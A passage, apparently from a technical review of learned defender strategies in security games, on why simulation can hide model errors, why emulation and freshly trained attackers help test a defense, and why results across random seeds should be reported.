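The 2τ bound holds whatever causes the errors, including a wrong model. If every payoff in the model is within τ of its real value, the computed strategy is at most 2τ worse than the best reply in reality. But more simulation cannot reveal this τ, because the simulator contains the same mistake. Suppose the model values target 2 at 1 for the attacker, but it is really worth 2. The defender's program computes an exploitability of 0 for guarding target 1 three-quarters of the time. An attack on target 2 actually earns 1.5 on average, while a defender who knew the true value could hold the attacker to 1.2.

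Testing outside the simulation can expose such errors. Hammar and Stadler note that most earlier work on automated intrusion response learned and tested strategies only in simulation, leaving it unclear how well the results carry over to real systems, so they tested their threshold strategies on an emulated network. Emulation can show that alerts are noisier or that a countermeasure works less well than the model assumes. It cannot correct the value the defender places on each outcome, and it covers only the attacks its designers include.

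A defender should therefore also train new attackers against the frozen defense and give them options that the original model left out. In the intrusion game, for example, a new attacker could choose which server to attack or spread its scans over several days to trigger fewer alerts. If it does much better than the original attacker, the defender can add its behavior to the model and solve the game again. At least one new attacker should use a different learning method from the one that trained the defense and get at least as much training as the original attacker.

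Learned solutions can differ from run to run, so experiments need several random seeds. In one hidden-move version of Hex, Rudolph and colleagues found that PSRO reached an equilibrium on some seeds but not others with the same settings. The NFSP results for the drone patrol and the payoff comparison for MetaDOAR use two seeds each, too few to show how much the results vary. Shahid and colleagues report averages over several seeds but give the variation only in supplementary logs.

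A defender who deploys only one of these runs should report the measured exploitability of all of them, choose the least exploitable one, and test it again with new attackers and new games. The defender should rely on the second score, because the first was used to choose the run and is likely to be too favorable.
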